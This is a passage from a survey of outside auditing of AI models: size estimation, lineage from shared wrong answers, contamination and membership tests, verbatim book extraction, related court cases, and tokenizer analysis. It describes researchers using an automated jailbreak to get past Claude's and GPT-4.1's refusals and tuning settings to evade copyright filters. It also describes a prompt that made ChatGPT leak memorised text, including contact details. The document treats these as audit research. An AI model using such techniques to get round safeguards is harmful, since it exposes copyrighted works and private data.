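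The calibration includes no models above 1.6 trillion parameters, but five of the eight estimates in the table are higher than that. Li acknowledges that the 3.2-fold band doesn't account for the extra uncertainty this creates. The best models also get nearly full marks in the first five tiers, so their ranking depends heavily on the sixth, which consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer. Models with training data similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro's may have an advantage on those questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with reasoning score 82% and 83% in the fifth tier, but 58% and 46% in the sixth.

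Li also published his questions, so later models may have trained on the answers. An auditor would need to generate a new set, which he says takes a few hours of computing.

### Estimates from speed and price

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates a model's size from how fast its API produces tokens and how much the provider charges. To produce a token, the hardware has to read every parameter in use from memory, so the speed limits the number of parameters in use. Suppose a provider's hardware reads 10 trillion bytes a second and the model produces 100 tokens a second, one at a time. The hardware can read at most 100 billion bytes per token, which allows for 100 billion parameters of one byte each, or 200 billion of half a byte. The price gives another limit, if the provider isn't selling at a loss.

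An outsider usually doesn't know the hardware, the number format, how many requests the provider processes together, or the provider's profit margin. Li says these unknowns make the estimates uncertain by a factor of two or more. He presents his own method as an alternative, but its uncertainty band is 3.2-fold, which he describes as comparable.

The two methods also measure different things. In a mixture-of-experts model, speed depends mainly on the number of parameters used for each token. Li found that knowledge correlates more closely with the total number, with an R-squared of 0.67 against 0.41 for the number used per token. Sturb and LawrenceC thought this comparison exaggerated the difference, because the typical error in the first version was 1.49-fold with the total and 1.69-fold with the number used per token. If Li is right, a model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion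 per token should look large by its knowledge and small by its speed, and both estimates could be correct.

### Wrong answers as evidence of ancestry

Li also uses the questions to test whether two models have a common ancestor. Two unrelated models may easily agree on the year a bridge opened if both are right, but they are unlikely to pick the same wrong year. Fingerprinting identifies which known model an endpoint serves, whereas this test compares any two models, even if their developers disclose nothing about their origins.

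For each pair of models, Li takes the questions from the fifth and sixth tiers that both answered wrongly and counts how often they gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 23 of 41 such questions. For models from different companies, the median is zero. Li interprets a rate of 30% or more as a sign of shared weights (if the models' correct answers also overlap heavily), 10% to 30% as a sign of a common ancestor, and less than 10% as a sign of separate training.

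Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 shared eight of nine wrong answers, which matches Anthropic's description of 4.1 as a post-training update. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 shared none of 22, which Li takes as a sign that OpenAI retrained the model. His control cases undermine that inference. Of the six pairs he tested whose relationship is public, four had at least ten wrong answers to compare, and three of those four shared fewer than 10% of them. For example, Nvidia made Nemotron-70B from Llama 3.1 70B, and the two models' correct answers overlapped heavily, but they shared only one of 12 wrong answers. Li thinks fine-tuning changed how Nemotron phrased its mistakes. OpenAI could equally have made GPT-5.1 by fine-tuning GPT-5.

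A high figure is better evidence of a connection, but the connection may be indirect. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 shared eight of 21 wrong answers, but both companies could have trained on the same mistaken web page. Some of the roughly 14,000 pairs of models from different companies will also match by chance. Errors in the answer key can create false matches too, because two models that both give the true answer are then counted as sharing a mistake. Sturb and LawrenceC add that the AI judge gave Claude models more credit because they tend to cite evidence, which could distort comparisons between companies.

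Li's most suspicious case is ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. It shared 36% to 50% of its wrong answers with each of four models from other developers. He suggests that Baidu trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs. The closest match, with Llama 3 70B, amounts to six of 12 wrong answers.

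## Testing whether a dataset was used in training

Developers' published summaries of their training data are too general to show whether a model was trained on a particular benchmark or book, so outsiders look for traces of the data in the model's behaviour.

The usual approach is membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, defined this as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data, using black-box access to the model. They trained a second model to recognise how the first model's predictions differ between records it trained on and records it didn't. The attack could work on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, where just showing that a person is in the data reveals something private.

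### Why single documents reveal so little

Language models are much harder to test this way. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a separate test set, so the researchers knew which documents were in the training data.

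The simplest method uses the loss, which is the average log-probability of a text's tokens with the sign reversed. A low loss means the model predicts the text well, perhaps because the text was in its training data. But some texts are easy for any model to predict, and three of the other methods are meant to correct for this. One subtracts a second model's loss on the same text, another divides the loss by the text's size after zlib compression, and a third compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered copies. The fifth method, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens.

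None of the five reached an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub. On a sample of the whole Pile, the best result for the largest model was 0.558, barely better than guessing.

Duan and colleagues found two main reasons. The first is that developers usually go through their pretraining data about once, so one document among billions hardly changes the model. The methods worked better on models that had gone through the same data several times. The second is that documents overlap. In the Pile's test portion, 32.5% of seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles and 39.3% of those in arXiv papers also appeared in the training portion. A model may therefore have trained on much of the wording of a document that wasn't in its training data.

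These methods also misclassify slightly edited text. When Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in training documents, the methods confidently classified the documents as new. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found the opposite error in earlier methods, which often flagged samples that merely resembled training data. They pointed out that a company accused in court could use these false positives to discredit the auditor.

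Better methods help only a little. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks, which compares the target with many reference models that the attacker trains. The attack worked on models with up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could hardly repeat this attack on a commercial model, because training even one comparable reference model would cost too much.

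### Adding up weak signals

To test whether a model was trained on a whole dataset, an auditor can combine evidence from many of the dataset's documents. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on language models, but only when evidence is combined in this way.

Averaging scores over many documents can make a weak method much more accurate. Suppose a method has an AUC of 0.55 for single documents. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, training documents score about 0.18 standard deviations higher on average than other documents. Averaging over 100 independent documents makes the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the same gap becomes 1.8 standard deviations, and the AUC for sets of 100 documents is about 0.90.

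Averaging also makes any other consistent difference between the two sets of documents easier to detect. If the suspected documents are older than the comparison documents, and the score depends slightly on age, averaging over 100 documents will make the effect of age look like strong evidence of training.

### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to different orderings of the same benchmark. The order of questions in the published file usually has no meaning, so a model that never trained on the file should assign that order no higher probability than any other. Five questions have 120 possible orders, so for such a model there is only a 1 in 120 chance that the published order is the most probable.

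The auditor computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and in m random orders. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model never trained on the file, is

p = (number of random orders more probable than the published one + 1) / (m + 1).

With 100 random orders, p can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01. To get much smaller values without billions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues split the file into 50 blocks and shuffle the questions within each. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published version. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

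To measure the test's sensitivity, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each inserted between one and 100 times. The test detected every set that appeared ten times or more, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less, but missed all three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at around four copies.

Oren and colleagues tested four open models for contamination from eight public benchmarks and found little. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of school science questions. Because they ran about 30 tests, one result this low is borderline evidence of contamination.

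Unusually, the ordering test lets the auditor set the false positive rate in advance without knowing anything about the training data, provided the dataset's published order is arbitrary. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged the same four datasets for models from Google, Meta and Mistral. All three developers may have trained on them, but grouping related questions together in a file would produce the same result. Oren and colleagues checked for this by also testing BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical literature. They suspected that at least 14 of the files in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, weren't in arbitrary order.

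A developer who shuffled or reworded the questions before training would probably escape detection. The test also doesn't work for novels, because the order of a novel's chapters isn't arbitrary. And despite the paper's title, the test needs grey-box access, because auditors must see the log-probability of text they supply, which many commercial APIs don't return.

### A test that needs only text

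Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, designed a test for this situation. The auditor gives the model the beginning of a document and records whether it correctly guesses the next token. The auditor then repeats the request, but first inserts 100-token extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset before the text.

If the dataset is new to the model, the extracts should help, because they show the model the dataset's vocabulary and format. If the model trained on the dataset, it already has this information, and the extra text may interfere with what it memorised. Each position gets +1 if the guess changes from wrong to right, −1 if from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. The score is (1 − μ)/2, where μ is the average over the positions that changed.

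Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two patent documents and Pythia-410M, a small open model.

| Document | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | μ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent text from the Pile, in the training data | 2 | 11 | (2 − 11)/13 = −0.69 | 0.85 |
| Patent from 2025, not in the training data | 10 | 1 | (10 − 1)/11 = 0.82 | 0.09 |

The score is the share of changed guesses that went from right to wrong, which was 11 of 13 for the first document and 1 of 11 for the second. Most cases are less clear. In one of the paper's experiments, the share was 20% for datasets the models had trained on and 7% for the others.

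Only about one position in ten changes when the auditor adds the extracts, and the rest contribute nothing to the score. An auditor testing random positions would have to test about 160 of them, sending 320 requests, to find 16 changes. An auditor who already knew where the changes were would need only 32 requests.

Nobody knows this in advance, but an auditor can guess. Lau and colleagues choose positions where at least the last two tokens also occur together in the extracts, starting with the longest matches. For instance, if the document's text so far ends in "semiconductor testing" and an extract contains "semiconductor testing system", the extract suggests "system" as the next word. This rule reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about a third as many requests. Auditing 100 documents at 16 positions each takes at most 3,200 requests.

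### Results on open models

Lau and colleagues tested 11 open models that have public training data and range from 125 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they compared datasets from its training data with datasets published later. The table gives average AUCs for whole datasets and single documents.

| Method | Access | Datasets | Single documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lau and colleagues' test | Black-box | 0.952 | 0.780 |
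| Continuing a passage word for word | Black-box | 0.732 | 0.542 |
| SimMIA | Black-box | 0.674 | 0.558 |
| SA-MIA | Black-box | 0.562 | 0.547 |
| CoDeC | Grey-box | 0.961 | 0.856 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | Grey-box | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| Min-K% | Grey-box | 0.599 | 0.580 |
| Loss | Grey-box | 0.585 | 0.589 |

SimMIA and SA-MIA rely on the model's continuations of a text. Lau and colleagues' test is close to a text-only version of CoDeC, which uses log-probabilities to measure the effect of adding related text. Tests for datasets worked almost as well without the probabilities.

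Lau and colleagues also set a threshold for each model using only the other models' results, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They caught 116 of the 129 cases in which a model had trained on a dataset, and they wrongly flagged nine of the 179 in which it hadn't.

Six of those nine errors involved the same dataset, patents from 2025. All 11 models were too old to have trained on it, so the test gave a false positive for more than half of them. An auditor who relied on the 5% average would greatly underestimate the risk of falsely accusing a developer of using recent patents.

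### Why it failed on commercial models

Lau and colleagues then tested five leading models through their APIs, spending at most $133 in total. They needed the models to continue a document instead of replying to it, so they used assistant prefill, a feature that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefill for tasks such as getting answers in a particular format.

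On open models, the correct next token was the model's first choice at 73% of positions with prefill, but at fewer than 2% when the same text was sent as a user message.

Prefill didn't have this effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Without the extracts, about 93% of their replies were in the assistant's own voice, and they produced the correct token at only about 1% of positions. Lau and colleagues don't treat any of the Claude scores as evidence of contamination, including Opus's 0.95 on biomedical papers, which would otherwise look like strong evidence of training. That score came from 19 guesses that went from right to wrong, and in all of them Opus had reformatted the text or started commenting on it.

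The other three models continued the text, but their scores were hard to interpret. The last two datasets in the table date from 2026 and served as controls.

| Dataset | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| US legal texts | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
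| Reddit posts from 2026 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

These models very probably trained on Wikipedia, yet DeepSeek V3 has a lower score for it than for either control. Kimi K2.6's scores for the two controls differ by 0.16, more than the gap between Wikipedia and Reddit for any of the three models. The controls may also be faulty. The AIME set had only 25 usable problems, and the developers of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro haven't said when the models' training data ends, so either model may have trained on some of the 2026 material.

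Lau and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the models' ability. A strong model already guesses most tokens of familiar text correctly, so the score depends on the few guesses that change. This explanation is plausible for ordinary prose, but it doesn't explain the low MMLU scores well. If nearly all of a model's guesses were already right, most changes would be from right to wrong, which would raise the score. But Kimi's score of 0.21 means that almost four in five changes were improvements.

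Auditors can no longer repeat this experiment on newer Claude models, because Anthropic removed prefill with the 4.6 generation. A Databricks forum post by cormierjohn, *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, quotes the error that Opus 4.7 returns: "This model does not support assistant message prefill." Like the restrictions on log-probabilities, this change removed a feature offered to ordinary customers that auditors had also used.

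### Is it detecting training, or just the date?

There is also reason to doubt the strong results on open models. Lau and colleagues knew the models hadn't trained on the comparison datasets because those datasets were newer. But newer text also differs in topic and style, and a test might respond to those differences.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, took eight collections that researchers had used to evaluate membership inference and tried to sort the training documents from the others without querying any model. Their simple classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight.

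One collection, WikiMIA, contrasts Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events after 2022. The best attack identified 43% of the training documents at a false positive rate of 5%. Das and colleagues identified 52% just by checking whether a page mentioned any date after 2022, and 95% with a classifier based on which words appeared.

Comparing documents from just before and just after a model's training cutoff doesn't fully solve the problem. Papers posted on arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to contain "GPT-4" or a term from a conference's submission template, because GPT-4 came out and the conference's deadline passed that month.

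Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no set of later documents is good enough for estimating a test's false positive rate. An auditor would have to know how the same model would have behaved if the developer had left the disputed data out. Nobody outside can retrain a commercial model to find out, and its behaviour on other documents isn't a reliable substitute.

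Comparing a published work with its own unpublished drafts doesn't work either. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about him. Publishing the book changed the rest of the web, so the alternative version is no longer a fair comparison.

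Lau and colleagues anticipated this criticism. They trained a classifier to tell their training and comparison datasets apart using only the text. It reached an AUC of 0.718, so the datasets differ in more than whether they were used in training. Their own test scored much higher, at 0.952, but comparing the two scores doesn't show how much of the test's success came from those same differences.

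Lau and colleagues' best reply is an experiment with the GSM8K math problems and the MBPP programming problems, which a text classifier can tell apart perfectly. They fine-tuned copies of Pythia-410M on one dataset, both or neither.

| Fine-tuned on | Score for GSM8K | Score for MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K only | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| MBPP only | 0.07 | 0.64 |

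The texts are the same in every row, yet the scores follow the training almost exactly, which is good evidence that training raises the score. However, each copy went through its data four times during fine-tuning, which leaves a much stronger trace than one pass in the middle of pretraining.

In a larger experiment, Lau and colleagues fine-tuned 14 models for a single pass, choosing at random which of 16 datasets each model would train on. This removed any systematic link between training and the date or style of the text. Their test still reached an AUC of 0.858. The method that divides loss by compressed size fell to 0.550, from 0.759 on the original datasets, so much of its earlier success probably came from differences between the texts. Counting correct guesses, without adding any extracts, reached up to 0.935 and beat their test. They expected this, because fine-tuning directly on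 a dataset makes that dataset unusually easy for the model to predict.

These experiments show that the test detects more than a text's date. They can't show how much of the 0.952 came from date and style, since that would require random assignment in pretraining. The patent errors and Kimi's two very different controls suggest that the kind of text still affects the results a good deal. Lau and colleagues say that black-box evidence can't prove a developer used particular data.

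### What a valid control needs

One improvement is to repeat the comparison on a model that couldn't have trained on the disputed data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for tabular models. If the test also separates the datasets on this "blind" model, the difference must lie in the data, and only the extra accuracy on the target model counts as a sign of training. Oren and colleagues used BioMedLM in much the same way. This check would catch many errors caused by differences in date or style, but it doesn't give an exact false positive rate because the blind model may differ from the target in other ways.

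To know the exact false positive rate of a test, someone has to make a random choice before publishing the data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that hides a random nine-digit number in the code of an article. The auditor later ranks the real number against the alternatives by the probability the model gives each. If the model never trained on the real number, that number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top k of N possible numbers is at most k/N, so a test that counts the top 1% as positive has a false positive rate of no more than 1%. The number must mean nothing to readers, or they might repeat it elsewhere.

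The ordering test follows the same logic if a benchmark's creators shuffled the questions at random, because the published order is then a random pick from many possible orders. Oren and colleagues urge creators to shuffle their questions and to announce that they did.

A publisher can also watermark text by using software that slightly favours words from a secret random list. A model that trains on enough of this text will favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this preference is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked, but hardly any publisher could supply 5% of a leading model's pretraining data.

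These precautions come too late for books and articles already online. Ranking hidden numbers also requires log-probabilities, and a number that appears only once will probably leave no measurable trace. For existing works, the only proof Zhang and colleagues accept is getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word.

### Keeping the questions private

Anyone who mainly wants a trustworthy benchmark score can avoid the problem by keeping the questions private. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, added a private test of office work to its Intelligence Index and gave more weight to private questions, "to prevent gaming". It also dropped GPQA Diamond, the public science test, because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the index's private tests.

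Using private test questions replaces a difficult statistical problem with trust in the company that runs the test. Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes the way LessWrong's readers checked Li's obscure facts. The questions aren't completely secret either, because the tester has to send them to the developer's machines. A developer that kept them could train its next model on them, so a careful tester would replace the questions regularly or get a binding promise that the developer won't store them.

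## Training data revealed by reproduced text and by tokenizers

A model that reproduces a long passage of a book word for word gives an auditor much stronger evidence than a membership score does. The auditor doesn't need a matched set of documents that the model never trained on, because the copying has few other explanations. Researchers have extracted such passages from commercial models since 2023, and courts in several countries have had to decide what the passages prove. Tokenizers can reveal roughly how much code, English and other languages a developer used, but not whether the developer used a particular book.

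### Why chance is a poor explanation

The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a model that has never trained on a novel gives the correct next token an average probability of one half, a generous figure for literary prose. Its chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens is (1/2)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵.

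Very predictable text needs a longer match. If the average probability per token is 0.8, the chance of matching 50 tokens is about 1 in 70,000, so an auditor who makes a million attempts should expect about 14 matches by luck. For 133 tokens, or roughly 100 words, the chance is about 1 in 8 trillion.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, chose their 50-token threshold by experiment. They looked for overlaps between a large training dataset and news articles written after it was compiled, and found none longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations. They doubled this length to be safe, and also excluded repetitive strings such as lists of numbers.

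Some long matches have other explanations. The opening of a famous novel appears on many websites, so a model that can recite it has trained on those words but not necessarily on the book. A model can also copy text from the prompt or from search results it retrieved while answering.

According to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*, the Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI and submitted ChatGPT answers that resembled its articles, but most of the articles dated from August and September 2024. OpenAI showed that its training data ended in April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. The judge provisionally concluded that ChatGPT had found the material online, and he refused an injunction. An auditor can avoid mistaking search results for training data by turning search off and testing only text published before the model's training data ends.

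### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues had to solve two problems with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT: it was trained to reply to text rather than continue it, and outsiders didn't know what was in its training data.

With ordinary prompts, the model seemed to have memorised almost nothing. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced were part of a copied 50-token sequence, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model with less chat training. The researchers then found an unusual kind of prompt that made the model stop responding like an assistant and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. This raised the rate of copying about 150-fold.

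To recognise copied text, the researchers combined four public training collections into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for each output. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including paragraphs from novels, whole poems and the contact details of dozens of people. The longest passage, from a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters. The count is a minimum because the search could miss text copied from outside the dataset.

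The researchers warned OpenAI in August 2023 and published 90 days later. The prompt didn't work on the other commercial models they tried. It was also a poor way to investigate a particular work, because the auditor couldn't choose which passages the model reproduced.

### Whole books in 2025

In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. The researchers chose most of the 13 because Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was known to have memorised them well.

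The researchers gave each model the start of a short passage, usually the book's first sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. If an unbroken run of words in the reply matched at least 60% of the rest of the passage, they asked for more text, sometimes hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known automated technique to get past this. They also adjusted each model's settings to avoid triggering the providers' copyright filters.

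They counted matches in several steps:

1. Find every run of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard any shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if they are no more than ten words apart, then discard any shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words, leaving out the gaps, and divide by the length of the book.

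Suppose an output matches the book for 60 words, differs by one word, matches for 30, differs by six, and matches for another 25. Step 2 joins the first two runs into a single 90-word run, step 3 adds the third, and all 115 matching words count. If the third run had only 15 words, step 2 would discard it, and the remaining 90 words would be too few to count. The method therefore misses some real copying but is unlikely to count coincidental matches.

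The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of asking for more text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

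Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, but most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of the book. Even so, the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced came to about 3,700 words.

As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. Every model failed at the first step, as expected. This is reassuring, but the control used only one book, and because no model got past the first step, it didn't check the procedure for counting long matches.

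Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and usually reported the run that recovered the most text, so the table doesn't rank the four companies. They say their results don't show whether Claude memorises more than the others or whether GPT-4.1 is safer. The results show that Gemini and Grok reproduced long passages on request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first.

The researchers notified all four companies on 9 September 2025, and all but xAI acknowledged the warning. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

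Even a nearly complete copy doesn't show whether the developer bought the book or pirated it, which was the crucial fact in *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

### What a failed extraction does not show

A model may have trained on a text, and even memorised it, without ever reproducing it for an auditor. GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of the book by starting again from the first sentence of each chapter and retrying after refusals, which showed that the refusals had hidden some of what the model had memorised.

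Nasr and colleagues measured how much an extraction attempt can miss, using GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. Earlier researchers had prompted it with the beginnings of training passages and identified 5,010 that it could complete exactly. Nasr and colleagues then sampled several hundred billion tokens from the model without using its training data to write prompts. They recovered only 1,799 of those passages (36%) but also found 618 that the earlier test had missed, so neither method found every memorized passage.

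Most training text probably can't be extracted from a model. Lau and colleagues asked open models to continue documents word for word, and the results only partly separated the datasets used in training from the others. They consider exact reproduction too strict a test for prose that a model has trained on only once. Famous books are easier to extract because they, or long quotations from them, appear many times in the data. A model trained on a little-known novel could therefore produce no match at all. Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War* was the only one of the 13 books that failed at the first step with all four models, but she can't tell from this whether any of the companies used it.

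### What courts have made of copied text

The clearest ruling comes from Germany, where GEMA, which manages song rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to questions as simple as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?" The court reasoned that the text was too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, it also accepted that comparing an output with the original can establish that a model has memorised a work.

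The court used the outputs to decide whether the model itself contained a copy of the lyrics. It didn't have to infer from them that the lyrics were in the training data, because OpenAI had agreed that they were. On 11 November 2025 it ruled that the model contained a copy, even if the lyrics were stored only as probability values, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the outputs. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* adds that the judges rejected OpenAI's defence under the European exception for text and data mining, because that exception doesn't cover lasting copies in a model.

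OpenAI has appealed. In April 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* reported the company's argument that models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. Extraction experiments show that this argument is at best incomplete, since a model can learn statistical relationships and still reproduce thousands of words of a book. The experiments can't settle the legal question of whether such a model is a "copy".

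The Munich court reached a similar conclusion about music on 31 July 2026, when it ruled against the song generator Suno. The court heard evidence from extraction research and compared the model to compressed formats such as JPEG and MP3, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Suno plans to appeal. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* notes that in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a 2025 case about an image generator, the High Court in London took a different approach to what counts as a copy.

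Extraction has mattered less in US courts so far. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, the 2025 rulings that found training could be fair use, both noted that the plaintiffs hadn't offered compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, it alleged that ChatGPT sometimes gave users the newspaper's articles verbatim, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). OpenAI now argues that this hardly ever happens. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a brief of 23 October 2026 in which the company said that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

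That is about one in 830,000 conversations. The figure is consistent with Ahmed and colleagues' results because few people ask ChatGPT to recite an old news article. The sample shows how often customers receive copies, which is relevant to whether ChatGPT replaces the newspaper, but it is weak evidence of how much a determined auditor could extract.

The sample of 20 million chats is in dispute. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The penalties could prevent OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). If the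 tools work as the publishers allege, OpenAI could check directly whether its training data contains an article, which outsiders must infer by querying the model.

The publishers have asked for an early ruling only on whether the training was lawful, so the judge could decide that without ruling on ChatGPT's outputs. Both sides were still waiting for a decision on 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

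### What a tokenizer's merge list reveals

An auditor can learn about the broad composition of a model's training data without querying the model. Developers often publish a closed model's tokenizer so that customers can estimate their bills. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the tokenizer also contains information about the text used to build it.

Most language models use tokenizers built with byte-pair encoding. The developer's software splits a large sample of text into bytes and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs. It merges the most common pair into a new token, updates the counts, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The tokenizer stores these merges in order because it uses them to split new text. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joined a semicolon to a line break. That pair is rare in prose but common in computer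 code, so the sample must have contained a lot of code.

The order of the merges also limits the possible proportions. Suppose a developer built a tokenizer from English and German text, and an auditor counts three letter pairs in samples of each language. The figures here are invented.

| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs in English | Per 1,000 pairs in German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| en | 12 | 34 |
| th | 30 | 4 |
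| er | 18 | 22 |

Let x be the share of English. The tokenizer's first merge is "en", so "en" must have been at least as common as "th" in the mixture:

12x + 34(1 − x) ≥ 30x + 4(1 − x), which gives x ≤ 0.625.

The second merge is "th", so "th" must have been at least as common as "er":

30x + 4(1 − x) ≥ 18x + 22(1 − x), which gives x ≥ 0.6.

Two merges are enough to show that English made up between 60% and 62.5% of the text.

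A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each merge gives an inequality for every pair that was less common at that step. The auditor's samples differ from the developer's text, so no set of proportions will satisfy every inequality. Hayase and colleagues therefore use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the proportions that violate the inequalities least.

They tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. Their reported squared errors correspond to a typical error of about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages, and just over 1 point for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages. Kinds of English text are harder to tell apart than languages because they share most of their vocabulary. Random guessing was off by about 20 points.

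Those tests took the auditor's samples from the same collections as the training text, which an outsider can't do with a commercial tokenizer. When the researchers used Wikipedia samples to estimate the mix of ten languages in a tokenizer trained on general web pages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 percentage points to 1.7. An auditor could still tell a tokenizer trained mostly on code from one trained mostly on English, but couldn't measure a language that makes up 1% of the data.

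### Findings for commercial tokenizers

| Tokenizer | Code | Languages other than English | Books in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 62.6% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% | 3.7% | 17.4% |
| Gemma (Google) | about 26% | 28.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (open) | 15.2% | 2.7% | 26.3% |

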